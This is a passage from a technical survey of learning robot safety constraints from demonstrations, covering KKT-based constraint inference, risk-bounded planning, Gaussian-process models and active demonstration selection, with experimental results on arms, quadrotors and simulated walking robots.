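Checking whether a point lies in a box takes almost no time. If two consecutive states lie in the same box, so does the straight line between them, whereas querying each state alone leaves the motion in between unchecked. Boxes can be extracted only when the constraint is linear in p, so for the ellipse a planner has to rely on queries.

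Neither approach helps if the guaranteed safe region is too small. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) note that this region can be tiny or disconnected, so they let plans pass through undecided space.

### What the theorem assumes

By Theorem 1, the guaranteed safe region lies inside the true safe set, and the guaranteed unsafe region lies inside the true unsafe set. Locally optimal demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions for the true θ, so the true θ is one of the consistent hypotheses and the general argument about consistent hypotheses applies.

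The KKT conditions are necessary for local optimality but not sufficient, so a path can satisfy them without being locally optimal. This doesn't weaken the theorem, because it can only add hypotheses. The following assumptions matter more:

- The learner knows the exact form of the constraint, for example one box or two.
- Every demonstration satisfies the conditions exactly.
- The learner has the robot's dynamics as formulas, together with all the other constraints that affected the demonstrator.
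- The true cost function belongs to the family of costs that the learner considers.

The last assumption is much weaker than knowing the cost. The learner treats the cost parameters as further unknowns, and a point is guaranteed safe only if it is safe under every cost that fits the demonstrations. In the dial example, if the cost is γ(x − 6)² with γ between 0.1 and 10, the multiplier becomes 6γ but θ is still 3, so not knowing γ doesn't change the inferred constraint.

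If γ could also be zero or negative, we could infer almost nothing from the demonstration. A technician with a negative γ wants to get away from 6, so a band from 1 to 3 would explain the stop at 3 equally well. With γ = 0, the technician has no reason to move, and any band that doesn't contain 3 is possible.

Chou and colleagues found the same effect with a robot avoiding a box. The learner could not certify anything using a family of costs with only two parameters, each between −5 and 5, because the family included costs that favour the longest possible path. With a family of 20 parameters, all positive, the learner recovered both regions exactly. What the learner can certify depends on how many different behaviours the family can explain, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to that.

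### What local optimality leaves undecided

The learner can prove less when it assumes only that the demonstrations are locally optimal. By Theorem 3, any place it can prove forbidden from locally optimal demonstrations, it could also prove forbidden from globally optimal ones and all the paths with a better objective value. The reverse is not true, because a globally optimal path satisfies the KKT conditions and others, so fewer hypotheses fit it.

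In one planar example, two demonstrations bend around a box. If the demonstrations are assumed to be globally optimal, the learner can prove that part of the box is forbidden. If they are assumed to be only locally optimal, it cannot prove that any area is safe or unsafe, because a horizontal wall of zero thickness would also make the bent paths locally optimal. The KKT conditions depend only on the constraint where the path touches it, not on what lies behind the surface.

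Knowing the obstacle's shape can make up for this. In a second example, two thin walls in different places would explain the demonstrations. If the learner knows that the obstacle is a single box, the box must extend to both places, and the learner recovers it exactly.

Theorem 3 compares the two approaches in the limit where the learner has every lower-cost path. In practice, a sampler finds only a small fraction of these paths, especially when the dynamics are complicated, so the KKT method can learn more. Chou and colleagues tested this on two robots.

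### The robot bartender

The first robot was an arm with seven joints that had to carry drinks to a customer at a bar. It had to keep the glass upright, keep every part of the arm clear of the furniture, and stay out of a zone around the customer, who might see a large sweeping motion as aggressive. These rules have 15 unknown numbers: three for the bar top, two for the cabinet, six for the tilt of the hand and four for the customer's zone.

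A person gave five demonstrations by moving the arm in virtual reality. Chou and colleagues tracked 18 points on the arm to check all of it for collisions. Human demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions only approximately, so the solver minimised the violation of stationarity and complementary slackness instead of requiring it to be zero. This took 17.2 seconds, and the learned safe and unsafe regions matched the true ones exactly.

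The earlier sampling method, run on the same demonstrations, learned the limits on tilt fairly well. But it didn't identify the bar top and the cabinet as forbidden, and it recovered only part of the safe set. It had to check 18 points, which made its program 18 times larger and limited the number of sampled paths it could use.

In a smaller test, the arm had to keep a heavy object out of an elliptical area around some glassware. Queries recovered the area exactly from only two demonstrations.

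### The quadrotor

The second robot was a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that carried a delicate load between two buildings. There were 23 unknown numbers: ten for the buildings, one for control effort, six for tilt and six for rotation speeds. Chou and colleagues computed six demonstrations that minimised a weighted sum of six terms, all with weight 1. They gave the learner only a range for each weight, from 0.01 to 3. The learner started with one box for the buildings and added a second because no single box fitted the data.

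| | Bartender arm | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown numbers | 15 | 23 |
| Demonstrations | 5, by a person | 6, computed |
| Time to find the constraint | 17.2 s | 19.4 s |
| Average time to classify one point | 16.4 s | 26.6 s |
| Average time to extract one box | 12.1 s | 43.0 s |

The sampling method did worse overall than the KKT method on the quadrotor, even though it had the exact cost function. It matched the KKT method on some simpler constraints, such as the limits on rotation speed. It had trouble with the buildings because a quadrotor can't change its velocity abruptly, which makes it hard to find lower-cost paths that show a single position is unsafe. With so many unknown constraints, it also tended to attribute violations to the wrong one.

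The table shows why boxes are useful to a planner. A thousand queries at 16.4 seconds each would take more than four and a half hours. Queries about the ellipse took only 0.073 seconds on average, and a planner that ran them directly found two new paths, one in 2 minutes and the other in 6.

The program grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, so a few informative ones are better than many that never come near a constraint. A demonstration that never touches an unknown constraint shows only that its own states are safe, and whatever that implies given the constraint's assumed shape.

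### A careless demonstrator

The exact result for the arm came from imperfect human demonstrations, which Theorem 1 doesn't cover. To see what can go wrong, suppose the forbidden band on the dial again runs from 3 to 5, but a careless technician stops at 2.8. The cost there is 10.24, about 14% more than the 9 the technician could have reached by continuing to 3.

The slope at 2.8 is −6.4, so the learner finds a multiplier of 6.4 and infers that θ = 2.8, which gives a forbidden band from 2.8 to 4.8. The error at the lower edge is harmless, since the learner only avoids some permitted settings. But the learner also certifies 4.9 as safe when it is forbidden.

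The technician never went near 4.9 and broke no rule. The assumed width carried the error to the far side of the band. Without knowing the width, the learner would have certified only settings up to 2.8, all of which are safe.

### What relaxing the conditions does to the guarantee

Replacing the strict conditions with penalties doesn't fix this. With θ = 2.8, the careless demonstration satisfies every condition, so the penalty is zero. With the true value of 3, the best multiplier is 6.4, which violates complementary slackness by 6.4 × 0.2 = 1.28. A solver that minimises the penalty will therefore choose 2.8 over the true value.

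The learner could stay safe by keeping every θ whose penalty is within some tolerance. With a tolerance of 1.28, it would keep all values from 2.8 to 3. It would then certify only settings up to 2.8 and from 5 upwards, which is correct. However, the tolerance is hard to choose. A person may be able to say that demonstrators are at most 14% worse than the best, but no general rule converts this into a limit on the penalty. If we multiply the cost function by 10, the technician is still 14% worse than the best, but the penalty for the true θ rises to 12.8.

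Chou and colleagues say this is why they can't guarantee conservative regions for suboptimal demonstrations, though they add that the regions still tend to be conservative in practice. That is probably because the relaxed program still strictly requires every demonstrated state to be safe. Suppose a second, careful technician stops at 3. The band can no longer start at 2.8, because that would forbid 3. The smallest remaining penalty is at θ = 3, so one careful demonstration at each edge can correct any number of careless ones.

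Measurement noise is more dangerous, because it can make a safe demonstration look like one that went further. If a sensor records two perfect stops at 3 as 2.9 and 3.1, the learner has to treat 3.1 as safe, and it then certifies 3.05, which is forbidden. More recordings make this worse, since the largest error in the unsafe direction sets the estimated boundary. A technician who actually enters the forbidden band has the same effect.

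Noise also disrupts the KKT conditions when the constraints are known and the cost function is not. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, point out that a noisy path has zero probability of lying exactly on a known constraint boundary. Complementary slackness then sets every multiplier to zero, as if there were no constraints. In the dial example, a learner who knew that the band starts at 3 and recorded a stop at 2.98 would conclude that the technician was aiming for 2.98. The usual relaxation loosens only stationarity, so it doesn't help. Rickenbach and colleagues replace the constraints with steep penalties, which gave better cost estimates in three simulated systems.

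### Learning without known dynamics

Most later work based on the KKT conditions, including *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), still assumes local optimality. According to Zhang and colleagues, approaches such as *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) need less knowledge of the constraint's shape, but they still require known dynamics and become slow with large datasets.

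In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which requires neither known dynamics nor a known shape. It trains a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. A second network then learns the constraint. It assigns a number to each state and action, and zero or less means "permitted".

The constraint network is trained on two signals. The first is a softened form of the KKT conditions, applied to the demonstrated steps. The exact conditions link all the time steps of a path, since an action may matter only for what happens much later. When Zhang and colleagues trained with these linked conditions, the calculation broke down numerically on two robots and the reward collapsed on the others. They therefore treat each step separately and compute λ directly from the constraint network's output instead of solving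 for it, so that λ rises smoothly as the output approaches zero.

The second source is a set of synthetic paths that the demonstrators could have taken but didn't:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random changes to the actions, 64 times over, and use the learned dynamics to predict where each version leads.
3. Add up the predicted rewards and an estimate of what the final state is worth.
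4. Keep the versions that score higher than the demonstrator's own actions under the same learned dynamics.
5. Train the constraint network to give the kept paths a positive average.

This resembles sampling lower-cost paths, but the paths exist only inside the learned model, so no robot has to execute them. The final-state estimate in step 3 matters because a path that earns high reward for a short time may end in a state where little further reward is possible.

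### The offline baseline

The main comparison method was ICSDICE, which is designed to learn from a fixed dataset (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024, *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*). It works with how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Liu and colleagues explain that, as with lower-cost paths, any achievable pattern of visits that earns more than an optimal expert's must include at least one forbidden pair. The learner estimates such patterns and, in each one, assigns a cost to at least one pair that the expert avoided.

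To estimate these patterns, ICSDICE needs a second dataset from other policies that may break the constraint. Collecting such data with a real robot could be dangerous. In the experiments with simulated robots, CF-KKT learned the constraint from 50,000 demonstrated steps, while ICSDICE had the same steps plus another 200,000 from suboptimal policies.

### Results with a known form

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler version for constraints whose form is known except for one number. It combines the learned dynamics with a mixed-integer program and uses a single demonstration. The names in the table are those of standard simulated robots.

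| Robot | Rule | True value | Estimate | ICSDICE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | minimum squared distance from an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
| Quadcopter | minimum squared distance from an obstacle | 64 | 64 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | minimum horizontal position | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | minimum horizontal position | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

A higher estimate means a stricter rule in all four cases, so none of this method's errors would let a robot break the true rule. This is probably because the learned limit lies where the demonstrator came closest to the true one. If the demonstrator obeyed the rule, the learned limit can't be laxer than the true limit. The dial, with its two edges, shows that this argument works only for rules with a single threshold. The ICSDICE estimate for BlockedAnt errs on the dangerous side, since it permits positions between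 −3.99 and −3.

### Results with a neural constraint

The full method, CF-KKT, learned forbidden areas in four two-dimensional mazes. Overlap was measured as the area shared by the true and learned forbidden regions, divided by their combined area. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE. For every method, the evaluation marked the 15% of the map with the highest danger scores as forbidden, so the overlap measures how well a method ranks places by danger, but not how well it sets the boundary between safe and forbidden areas.

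Planning with the maps learned by CF-KKT broke the rule in 4% to 9% of time steps, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Planning with the true map still broke it in up to 6% of time steps, because the controller cut corners.

The hardest tests used five walking or running robots in the simulator MuJoCo. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, on which the robot broke the rule.

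| Robot | Forbidden | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| BlockedAnt | summed speed of four joints above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| BlockedHopper | foot joint bent more than 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah | position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker | forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

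CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five and earned more reward on BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper. The difference for HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between the ten runs and could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues trained the final policies on the suboptimal data too, after removing the steps that the learned constraint rejected, so only the constraint was learned without unsafe data.

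The last column shows how much the method depends on knowing the reward. When a network learned the reward from examples, violations rose on every robot and exceeded those of ICSDICE on two of them. The KKT conditions use the reward's slope, which a network can get wrong even when it predicts the reward accurately. Training the network to match the true slopes as well reduced violations, but a learner that has the true slopes already knows most of what matters about the reward.

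Zhang and colleagues also tested the two training signals separately. With the synthetic paths alone, the network ranked states well but rejected every step in the suboptimal data, and robots trained on the remaining steps earned very little reward. The HalfCheetah committed no violations because it hardly moved. With the KKT signal alone, the network permitted too many steps on four of the five robots. Using both signals came closest to the true share of permitted steps.

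### The guarantees that CF-KKT gives up

CF-KKT returns a single best guess rather than the set of consistent hypotheses, so its network classifies every state as safe or unsafe, never as unsure, even when the state is unlike any in the demonstrations. It may also classify demonstrated states as unsafe, because a penalty makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

On every robot, the learned constraint permitted fewer of the suboptimal steps than the true rule did. This doesn't show that the constraint is conservative, because the smaller set it permits may still include unsafe steps. On BlockedHopper, the network permitted 24% of the steps, while 45% were truly safe. But it rated a random unsafe state as more dangerous than a random safe one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

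The synthetic paths rely on a lemma that any path scoring better than the demonstration must break the rule somewhere. The lemma holds only if the demonstrator is globally optimal and the dynamics and estimates of future reward are exact. CF-KKT therefore depends on global optimality, which the 2020 method was designed not to assume. The technician stopped at 3, but a synthetic path that jumps to 6 would score higher, so the network would learn that 6 is forbidden.

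The lemma's conclusion held fairly well on the MuJoCo robots, where between 92% and 100% of the selected paths contained a violation. But the training treats the whole path as suspect when perhaps only one step violates the constraint, and on BlockedHopper a quarter of the states on the selected paths were safe. The HalfCheetah paths never violated the constraint on the first step, but 83% were in violation by the last, because a change of action takes time to affect the robot's position.

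The paper's theoretical analysis covers only the simpler version with a known form. A small change in the weights of the dynamics network changes the estimated constraint by at most a constant times the size of that change, plus a much smaller term (Proposition 1). If the constant is 5, for example, a change of 0.01 in the weights moves the estimate by at most about 0.05. The constant depends on the problem and can be large.

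The proposition concerns stability rather than accuracy, because it compares two nearby networks that may both be far from the real dynamics. It also assumes a very smooth dynamics model and a clear separation between the steps that touch the constraint and those that don't. The networks in the experiments use units whose response has a sharp corner, so they don't strictly meet the smoothness condition.

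## Planning and asking for more demonstrations when the guaranteed region is too small

A robot that must stay in the guaranteed safe region can reach its goal only if the region contains its start, its goal and a path between them, and often it doesn't. If one demonstration crosses a kitchen and another crosses the hall, but none uses the door between them, the region may have two disconnected parts, with no permitted path from one room to the other. In their 2020 work on uncertainty-aware planning, Chou and colleagues give the example of an arm in a cluttered home, where demonstrations would have to press against each of the many obstacles before any path could be guaranteed safe.

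One response is to plan through undecided space while keeping the risk low, as Chou and colleagues do. The other is to ask for more demonstrations and choose them well, as in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*.

### Recovering every consistent constraint

To measure risk, a planner needs the whole set of consistent hypotheses, not just the regions on which they all agree. Chou and colleagues assume that the forbidden set is a union of boxes and that the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions. A candidate constraint is then a list of face positions, so it is a single point in a space of parameters. Where a demonstration presses against a face, it fixes that face's position, and elsewhere it only keeps the face off the visited points. The consistent hypotheses therefore fill a finite number of boxes in parameter space, which an algorithm can collect:

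1. Find the largest box of parameters in which every point satisfies the KKT conditions.
2. Remove that box from the search.
3. Repeat until nothing is left.

If the algorithm stops, its boxes cover every consistent constraint (Theorem 1), and it always stops when the constraint is a union of boxes (Theorem 2). For constraints with tilted or curved faces, Chou and colleagues use slanted shapes called zonotopes instead of boxes, but they do not prove that the search ends.

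In the earlier example, the technician turned the dial down from 9 and stopped at the desired setting of 6. If the dial is marked from 0 to 12, the forbidden band, which is 2 wide, can't overlap the settings from 6 to 9, so its lower edge θ lies between 0 and 4 or between 9 and 10. The algorithm finds the longer interval first, then the shorter one, and stops.

### From a prior to a belief

A list of possibilities contains no probabilities. These come from a prior p(θ), which states how plausible each constraint was before anyone saw a demonstration. Chou and colleagues treat the demonstrations as equally probable under every constraint that makes them locally optimal and as impossible under all others. Updating the prior then means deleting the inconsistent constraints and scaling up the rest:

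b(θ) = p(θ) / ∫ p(θ′) dθ′ for θ in F, and b(θ) = 0 otherwise

The integral runs over F, the set of consistent hypotheses. The result b is the belief.

With a uniform prior on the dial, the belief is spread evenly over intervals with a total length of 5. A setting of 5 is forbidden if θ is between 3 and 4, so jumping straight to it carries a risk of 20%. Turning the dial gradually from 6 down to 1 carries a risk of 80%, because it crosses the band wherever the band lies below 6. A planner therefore has to compute the risk of a whole path rather than rely on the risks of its separate points.

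### Trading risk against cost

Chou and colleagues give the planner three possible objectives. It can minimize the path's cost while keeping the probability of constraint violation at or below ε, minimize the probability of violation itself, or minimize the ratio of cost to probability of safety.

Suppose a short route costs 10 and a detour costs 12. Of the hundred constraints consistent with the demonstrations, ten forbid the short route and none forbids the detour. If all hundred are equally likely, the short route has a 10% risk of violating the true constraint. A planner with a 5% risk limit takes the detour. A planner that minimizes cost divided by the probability of satisfying the constraint compares 10/0.9 = 11.1 with 12/1 = 12 and takes the short route.

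The next example uses the same demonstrations and changes only the prior, so that each of the ten unfavourable constraints has a different weight from the other ninety.

| Weight of each of the ten | Risk of the short route | Cost divided by probability of safety | Choice by ratio | Choice with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third | 3.6% | 10.4 | short | short |
| equal | 10% | 11.1 | short | detour |
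| triple | 25% | 13.3 | detour | detour |

The route chosen using the ratio switches to the detour once the weight exceeds 1.8. A planner restricted to the guaranteed safe region takes the detour in every row, because it checks only whether any consistent constraint forbids a route.

The ratio comes from results on search problems, where options are tried one at a time until one works. It suits a robot that can back out of a failed attempt. But it has no term for how much harm a violation does, so a scratched table and a broken arm count the same.

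Computing the probability that a path is safe is usually intractable if done exactly. The planner therefore chooses a path together with several boxes of constraint parameters, requires the path to be safe under every constraint in those boxes, and adds up the probability that the belief assigns to them. The boxes may leave out some constraints under which the path is also safe, so the sum is a lower bound on the path's probability of safety. By Theorem 3, a path found this way meets the risk limit, though it may not be optimal among paths that do.

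### Learning on the way

The robot also updates its belief while it moves. In the route example, suppose a sensor reading rules out 50 of the 90 constraints that permit the short route and none of the 10 that forbid it. The risk rises from 10% to 20%, so the planner may turn back.

Sensor readings can be ambiguous. For example, a torque sensor in an arm's joint may show only that something beyond that joint has touched an obstacle. The update then keeps every constraint that forbids at least one of the possible contact points. Processing such a reading is slow because the solver needs a yes/no variable for each possible point. Chou and colleagues needed 30 minutes to process a contact with 300 candidate points, but 1.4 seconds to process a laser scan of 30,000 points whose status was known.

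If no unexpected obstacles appear, the robot only has to change its plan in undecided space, so the planner can compute a contingency in advance for each undecided part of the path.

### What survives of the guarantee

The planner no longer provides a proof that a particular path is safe. The claim that the list of constraints is complete still holds, and so does the risk limit, provided that the prior is right, the true constraint has the assumed shape and the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions.

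Even the risk limit holds only for the exact version of the planner. One faster version uses a linear approximation of the sum of volumes, so its plans may exceed the limit. For complicated robots, Chou and colleagues draw a finite sample of constraints, often 100, and plan against those, so constraints outside the sample don't affect the path.

### Experiments with uncertain obstacles

Chou and colleagues tested the approach in three simulated tasks. The second column of the table gives the number of unknown parameters.

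| Task | Unknowns | Demonstrations | Measure | Belief-based planner | Other planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a payload of unknown weight | 7 | 1 | average violations | 0.54 | sampled constraints 1.30; optimistic 9.10 |
| Seven-joint arm at a storage rack | 6, later 12 | 2 | distance moved, in radians | 8.19 | without demonstrations 18.24; optimistic 143.31 |
| Quadrotor in a maze | 30 | 5 | control effort | 1.28 | guaranteed safe 6.29; optimistic 5.51 |

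In the first task, the quadrotor had only 30 time steps, too few for any plan that satisfied every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. The planner minimized risk instead, and the lowest-risk path it found had a 69.1% probability of being safe under its belief about the constraint. The optimistic planner avoided little more than the guaranteed unsafe region and produced about 17 times as many violations.

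The observed number of violations closely matched the predictions. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the prior is accurate, because the experimenters sampled the "true" constraints from the belief itself.

In the arm experiment, the arm hit a box on its way around the shelf that no demonstration had revealed. A one-box model had fit the data until then, but no single box could fit the demonstrations, the free space already crossed and the new contact. The learner therefore switched to a two-box model and planned again.

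The maze example comes closest to offering both safety and efficiency. A planner confined to the guaranteed safe region found a path, but its path cost was nearly five times that of the belief-based planner. The belief-based planner could cross undecided space without colliding because it had to see each doubtful place from within two metres, with a clear line of sight, while it still had room to brake. But this rule needs a reliable sensor, and the braking calculation used a simplified model of the quadrotor.

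### A Gaussian-process model of the constraint

Boxes describe trees and hillsides poorly. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* replaces them with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For every point p, it gives an expected value and a standard deviation for g(p), where g(p) ≤ 0 means p is permitted. A formula called the kernel determines how closely the values at two points are related. The standard deviation is small near the data and large far from it.

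The data come from the KKT conditions in three steps:

1. For each moment of a demonstration, a solver sets the unknown constraint's multiplier to zero and tries to satisfy the conditions using only the known constraints. If it can't, the path must be touching the unknown boundary, so g = 0 there.
2. The solver then finds the direction in which the boundary pushes on the path. It can recover this direction but not the strength of the push.
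3. It discards points where more than one direction would explain the demonstration.

The Gaussian process is fitted to the remaining zero values and directions. Training also favors fits that classify all the demonstrated states as safe, but it can't guarantee this because a Gaussian distribution always gives some probability to positive values.

If g has an expected value of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at some point, that point is safe with a probability of 97.7%. For a path, the planner computes the probability that all its points are safe, taking into account how the points depend on each other. If each of 30 points has a 95% probability of being safe, the path has a 95% probability of being safe if the points are always either all safe or all unsafe, but only 21% if they are independent.

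The table shows the share of states the model misclassified, first when it used only the expected value, then when it required a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, which corresponds to 99% confidence at each point.

| Task | Demonstrations | Wrongly called safe, without and with margin | Wrongly called forbidden, without and with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a cup | 4 | 0.00%, 0.00% | 0.02%, 4.68% |
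| Car below a maximum elevation | 9 | 1.74%, 0.04% | 0.42%, 66.31% |
| Quadrotor near two boxes | 24 | 3.23%, 0.14% | 1.65%, 87.19% |
| Quadrotor near a tree | 25 | 0.59%, 0.00% | 0.73%, 37.77% |
| Three-joint planar arm | 50 | 1.40%, 0.00% | 0.66%, 73.49% |

The expected value alone is very accurate. By comparison, for the tree, the earlier KKT method with six boxes wrongly classified 14.9% of states as safe. Adding the margin removes almost all the dangerous errors, but for the car it also rules out two thirds of the map. This is similar to the problem of the small guaranteed region, because far from the data the model's uncertainty is too high for any state to be classified as safe.

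Five plans for the car and six for the quadrotor near the tree were each computed to be at least 90% safe, and all of them satisfied the true constraint. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if each plan had an independent 10% chance of failing, all eleven would still succeed 31% of the time.

### Choosing the next demonstration

More data near the boundary would shrink the uncertain area, and the learner can ask for it. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, in *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, had already inferred a probability distribution over constraints and noted that it makes active learning possible. The December 2025 method does this for motion in continuous spaces. It can't dictate the demonstrator's path, but it can choose where the path starts and ends. Each round has five steps:

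1. Fit the Gaussian process to the demonstrations collected so far.
2. Draw several complete candidate functions from it, by adding a random combination of 1,000 wave-like functions to the expected value and correcting the sum to fit the data. Each candidate has its own boundary, where its value is zero.
3. On each candidate boundary, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal such that the shortest lawful path between them should touch the boundary near that point.
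5. Collect the demonstrations and add them to the data.

In step 4, if the candidate obstacle bulges outwards at the uncertain point, the learner moves slightly into the obstacle, draws a line parallel to its surface, and places the start and the goal where the line comes out on either side. A demonstrator who wants a short path between them will go around the bulge, touching it. If the surface is dented instead, a line perpendicular to it works better. Because the true shape is unknown, the learner requests both demonstrations.

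The start and the goal must each pass two safety tests. The candidate function has to permit them by a small margin, and the Gaussian process has to assign each at least a set probability of being safe. This threshold was 0.55 in most experiments, and 0.3 for the start in the perpendicular search. If the two ends were independent, a pair that barely passed at 0.55 would have about a 30% chance of both being safe. The solver often treats these tests as penalties, so it may return points that fail them.

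The low threshold did no harm in simulation, where the program that produced the demonstrations had access to the true constraint. With a human demonstrator, the method might request a demonstration that starts in a dangerous place, and the person would have to notice and refuse.

The comparison method chose starts and goals at random. Accuracy is the share of sampled points classified correctly.

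| Simulated robot | Accuracy with random choice | Accuracy with active choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, three constraints | 97.9%, 99.1%, 94.9% | 99.96%, 100%, 99.6% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| Point robot in a plane, four constraints | 99.0%, 98.7%, 96.5%, 96.9% | 99.5%, 99.6%, 99.6%, 97.6% |
| Point robot in space | 97.2% | 99.1% |

The gains range from half a percentage point to five points. Even small gains matter because most of the space is easy to classify and the remaining errors lie near the boundary, where a planner looking for short paths is likely to go. For the quadcopter, the error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. The active method was also more accurate in every round. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* doesn't explicitly state that both methods had the same number of demonstrations in each round, so the benefit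 per demonstration is a little less certain than it appears from the table. For a real seven-joint arm, the improvement is visible in plots, but there is no accuracy figure because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

### The most informative demonstrations are the riskiest

Both Gaussian-process methods learn the boundary only from moments when the demonstrator touches it. A driver who stays far from a cliff edge shows that the middle of the road is safe, but not where the safe region ends. Covering the boundary well therefore requires demonstrators to operate at it, where a small mistake violates the constraint.

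Suppose a person guides a robot's hand along the edge of a forbidden zone, with random position errors that have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If the person aims exactly at the limit, the hand enters the zone half the time. Aiming 2 centimetres short reduces this to about 2%, but the learning method is based on the assumption that the person went as far as the rule allows, so it places the boundary about 2 centimetres short of its true position. Active learning makes this trade-off between safety and accuracy more pressing, because the person is asked for paths that touch the boundary where least is known about it.

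Uncertainty-aware planning moves the risk from the demonstrator to the robot. The robot can learn a lot from bumping into something, which is acceptable for a padded arm beside a shelf but not for a car beside a pedestrian. Seeing an obstacle from a distance, as in the maze, is better where sensors allow it. But some constraints have no visible boundary, such as how heavy a load a quadrotor's motors will tolerate.

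The synthetic violations of Zhang and colleagues endanger neither the demonstrator nor the robot, but the constraint learned from them carries no guarantee.

### When a proof becomes a probability

A guaranteed safe region depends on which constraints are possible, while a probability also depends on how plausible each one is. Suppose demonstrations reveal an obstacle's sides and its bottom, which is at ground level, but not its top, which is between 3 and 5 metres high. With a uniform prior, flying over at 4.5 metres has a 75% chance of being safe. If the designer had allowed heights of up to 9 metres, the chance would be 25%. Chou and colleagues also tried a prior that favours larger obstacles, which produced more cautious paths. In this example, it would lower the 75% to 70%. The demonstrations are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which prior is right.

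A route's 90% probability of being safe under the belief reflects uncertainty about which constraint is true, not how often trips will succeed. The constraint is fixed, so if it is one of the ten that forbid the short route, every trip along that route breaks the rule. A robot that makes the trip a thousand times has a 90% chance of no violations and a 10% chance of a thousand, unless it can detect the first violation and learn from it.

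In the Gaussian-process methods, the kernel supplies much of the prior over constraints. The planner's 90% confidence level is correct if the true constraint is a random draw from the fitted Gaussian process. A smooth kernel assigns very low probability to a thin wire between two well-explored areas, even if one is there.

Safe Bayesian optimisation has a similar difficulty. It tunes a machine by trial and error, using a Gaussian process to avoid dangerous settings. Its usual safety proofs require a known upper bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm, which measures how large and uneven the function is relative to the kernel. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that engineers currently cannot derive such a bound from what they realistically know. If the bound is too low, the algorithm can easily violate the safety constraints, and if it is too high, the algorithm may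 run out of new settings it is allowed to try. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can ensure these algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on this bound.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the bound from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Such a proof still needs assumptions about the function, because a finite set of measurements cannot rule out a narrow spike between the measured points.

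## Constraints learned from cars with different handling

A driver who never comes within 40 metres of a wall at 20 metres per second may be following a rule about distance, or the car may have weak brakes. The recordings look the same in both cases. The difference matters when someone applies the learned limit to another car, which may then stop far too early or crash.

Kim and colleagues developed a method that learns one constraint from many tasks. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri et al., 2025) proved that the constraint such a method learns depends on both the rule the demonstrator follows and the machine the demonstrator operates.

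### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues have in mind a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. Their learner's alternation between costs and policies is a game between two players:

max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π of [ J(πE, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ]

Here J(π, f) is the expected total of f over a run under policy π, πE is the expert's policy, c is a candidate cost and λ is its weight. The policy player chooses π to maximize expected reward minus the penalty λc. The constraint player chooses the c that gives π the highest expected cost compared with πE.

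Suppose a robot can reach its goal through the kitchen for a reward of 10, the study for 9.5, the hall for 9 or the garden for 6, and the expert always takes the hall. The policy player first goes through the kitchen, so the constraint player puts a cost on the kitchen. The policy player then switches to the study, and the constraint player puts a cost on that too. In the third round the policy player takes the hall, and no cost can distinguish its route from the expert's. The game has identified the two forbidden rooms and put no cost on the garden.

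The policy player may break the true rule while it learns, so the game should be run in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues instead generate the violations inside a learned model.

Kim and colleagues' safety guarantee holds for at least one round's policy, but the learner can't identify that round without knowing the true cost. In practice, they pick the constraint that performs best on held-out data. Their proof bounds the average over all rounds, so a robot could instead pick one round's policy at random at the start of each run. This mixture meets the bound for the same reason that CoCoRL's mixtures of safe policies are safe.

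### Why a single task forbids too much

In the example, the garden stays permitted only because the policy player never goes there. Reinforcement learning often adds an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its actions so that it keeps exploring. With this bonus, the policy player might take the garden route in 5% of its runs. The expert never does, so the constraint player can separate the policy player from the expert slightly better by forbidding the garden too. In the end it forbids every place the expert didn't visit. The maximum-likelihood method of Scobee and Sastry has a similar tendency.

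A second task can correct this. If another expert has to fetch something from the garden, a penalty on entering the garden would apply to that expert too, so the constraint player gains nothing by adding it. The kitchen and the study stay forbidden because neither expert enters them.

The multi-task version has a policy player and a weight λ for each task, and a single constraint player that uses data from all the tasks. The learner discards any candidate cost that gives any expert a total cost above zero. It then requires every policy's total cost to be at or below zero, because a new task has no expert whose total could serve as the limit.

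### How many tasks are enough

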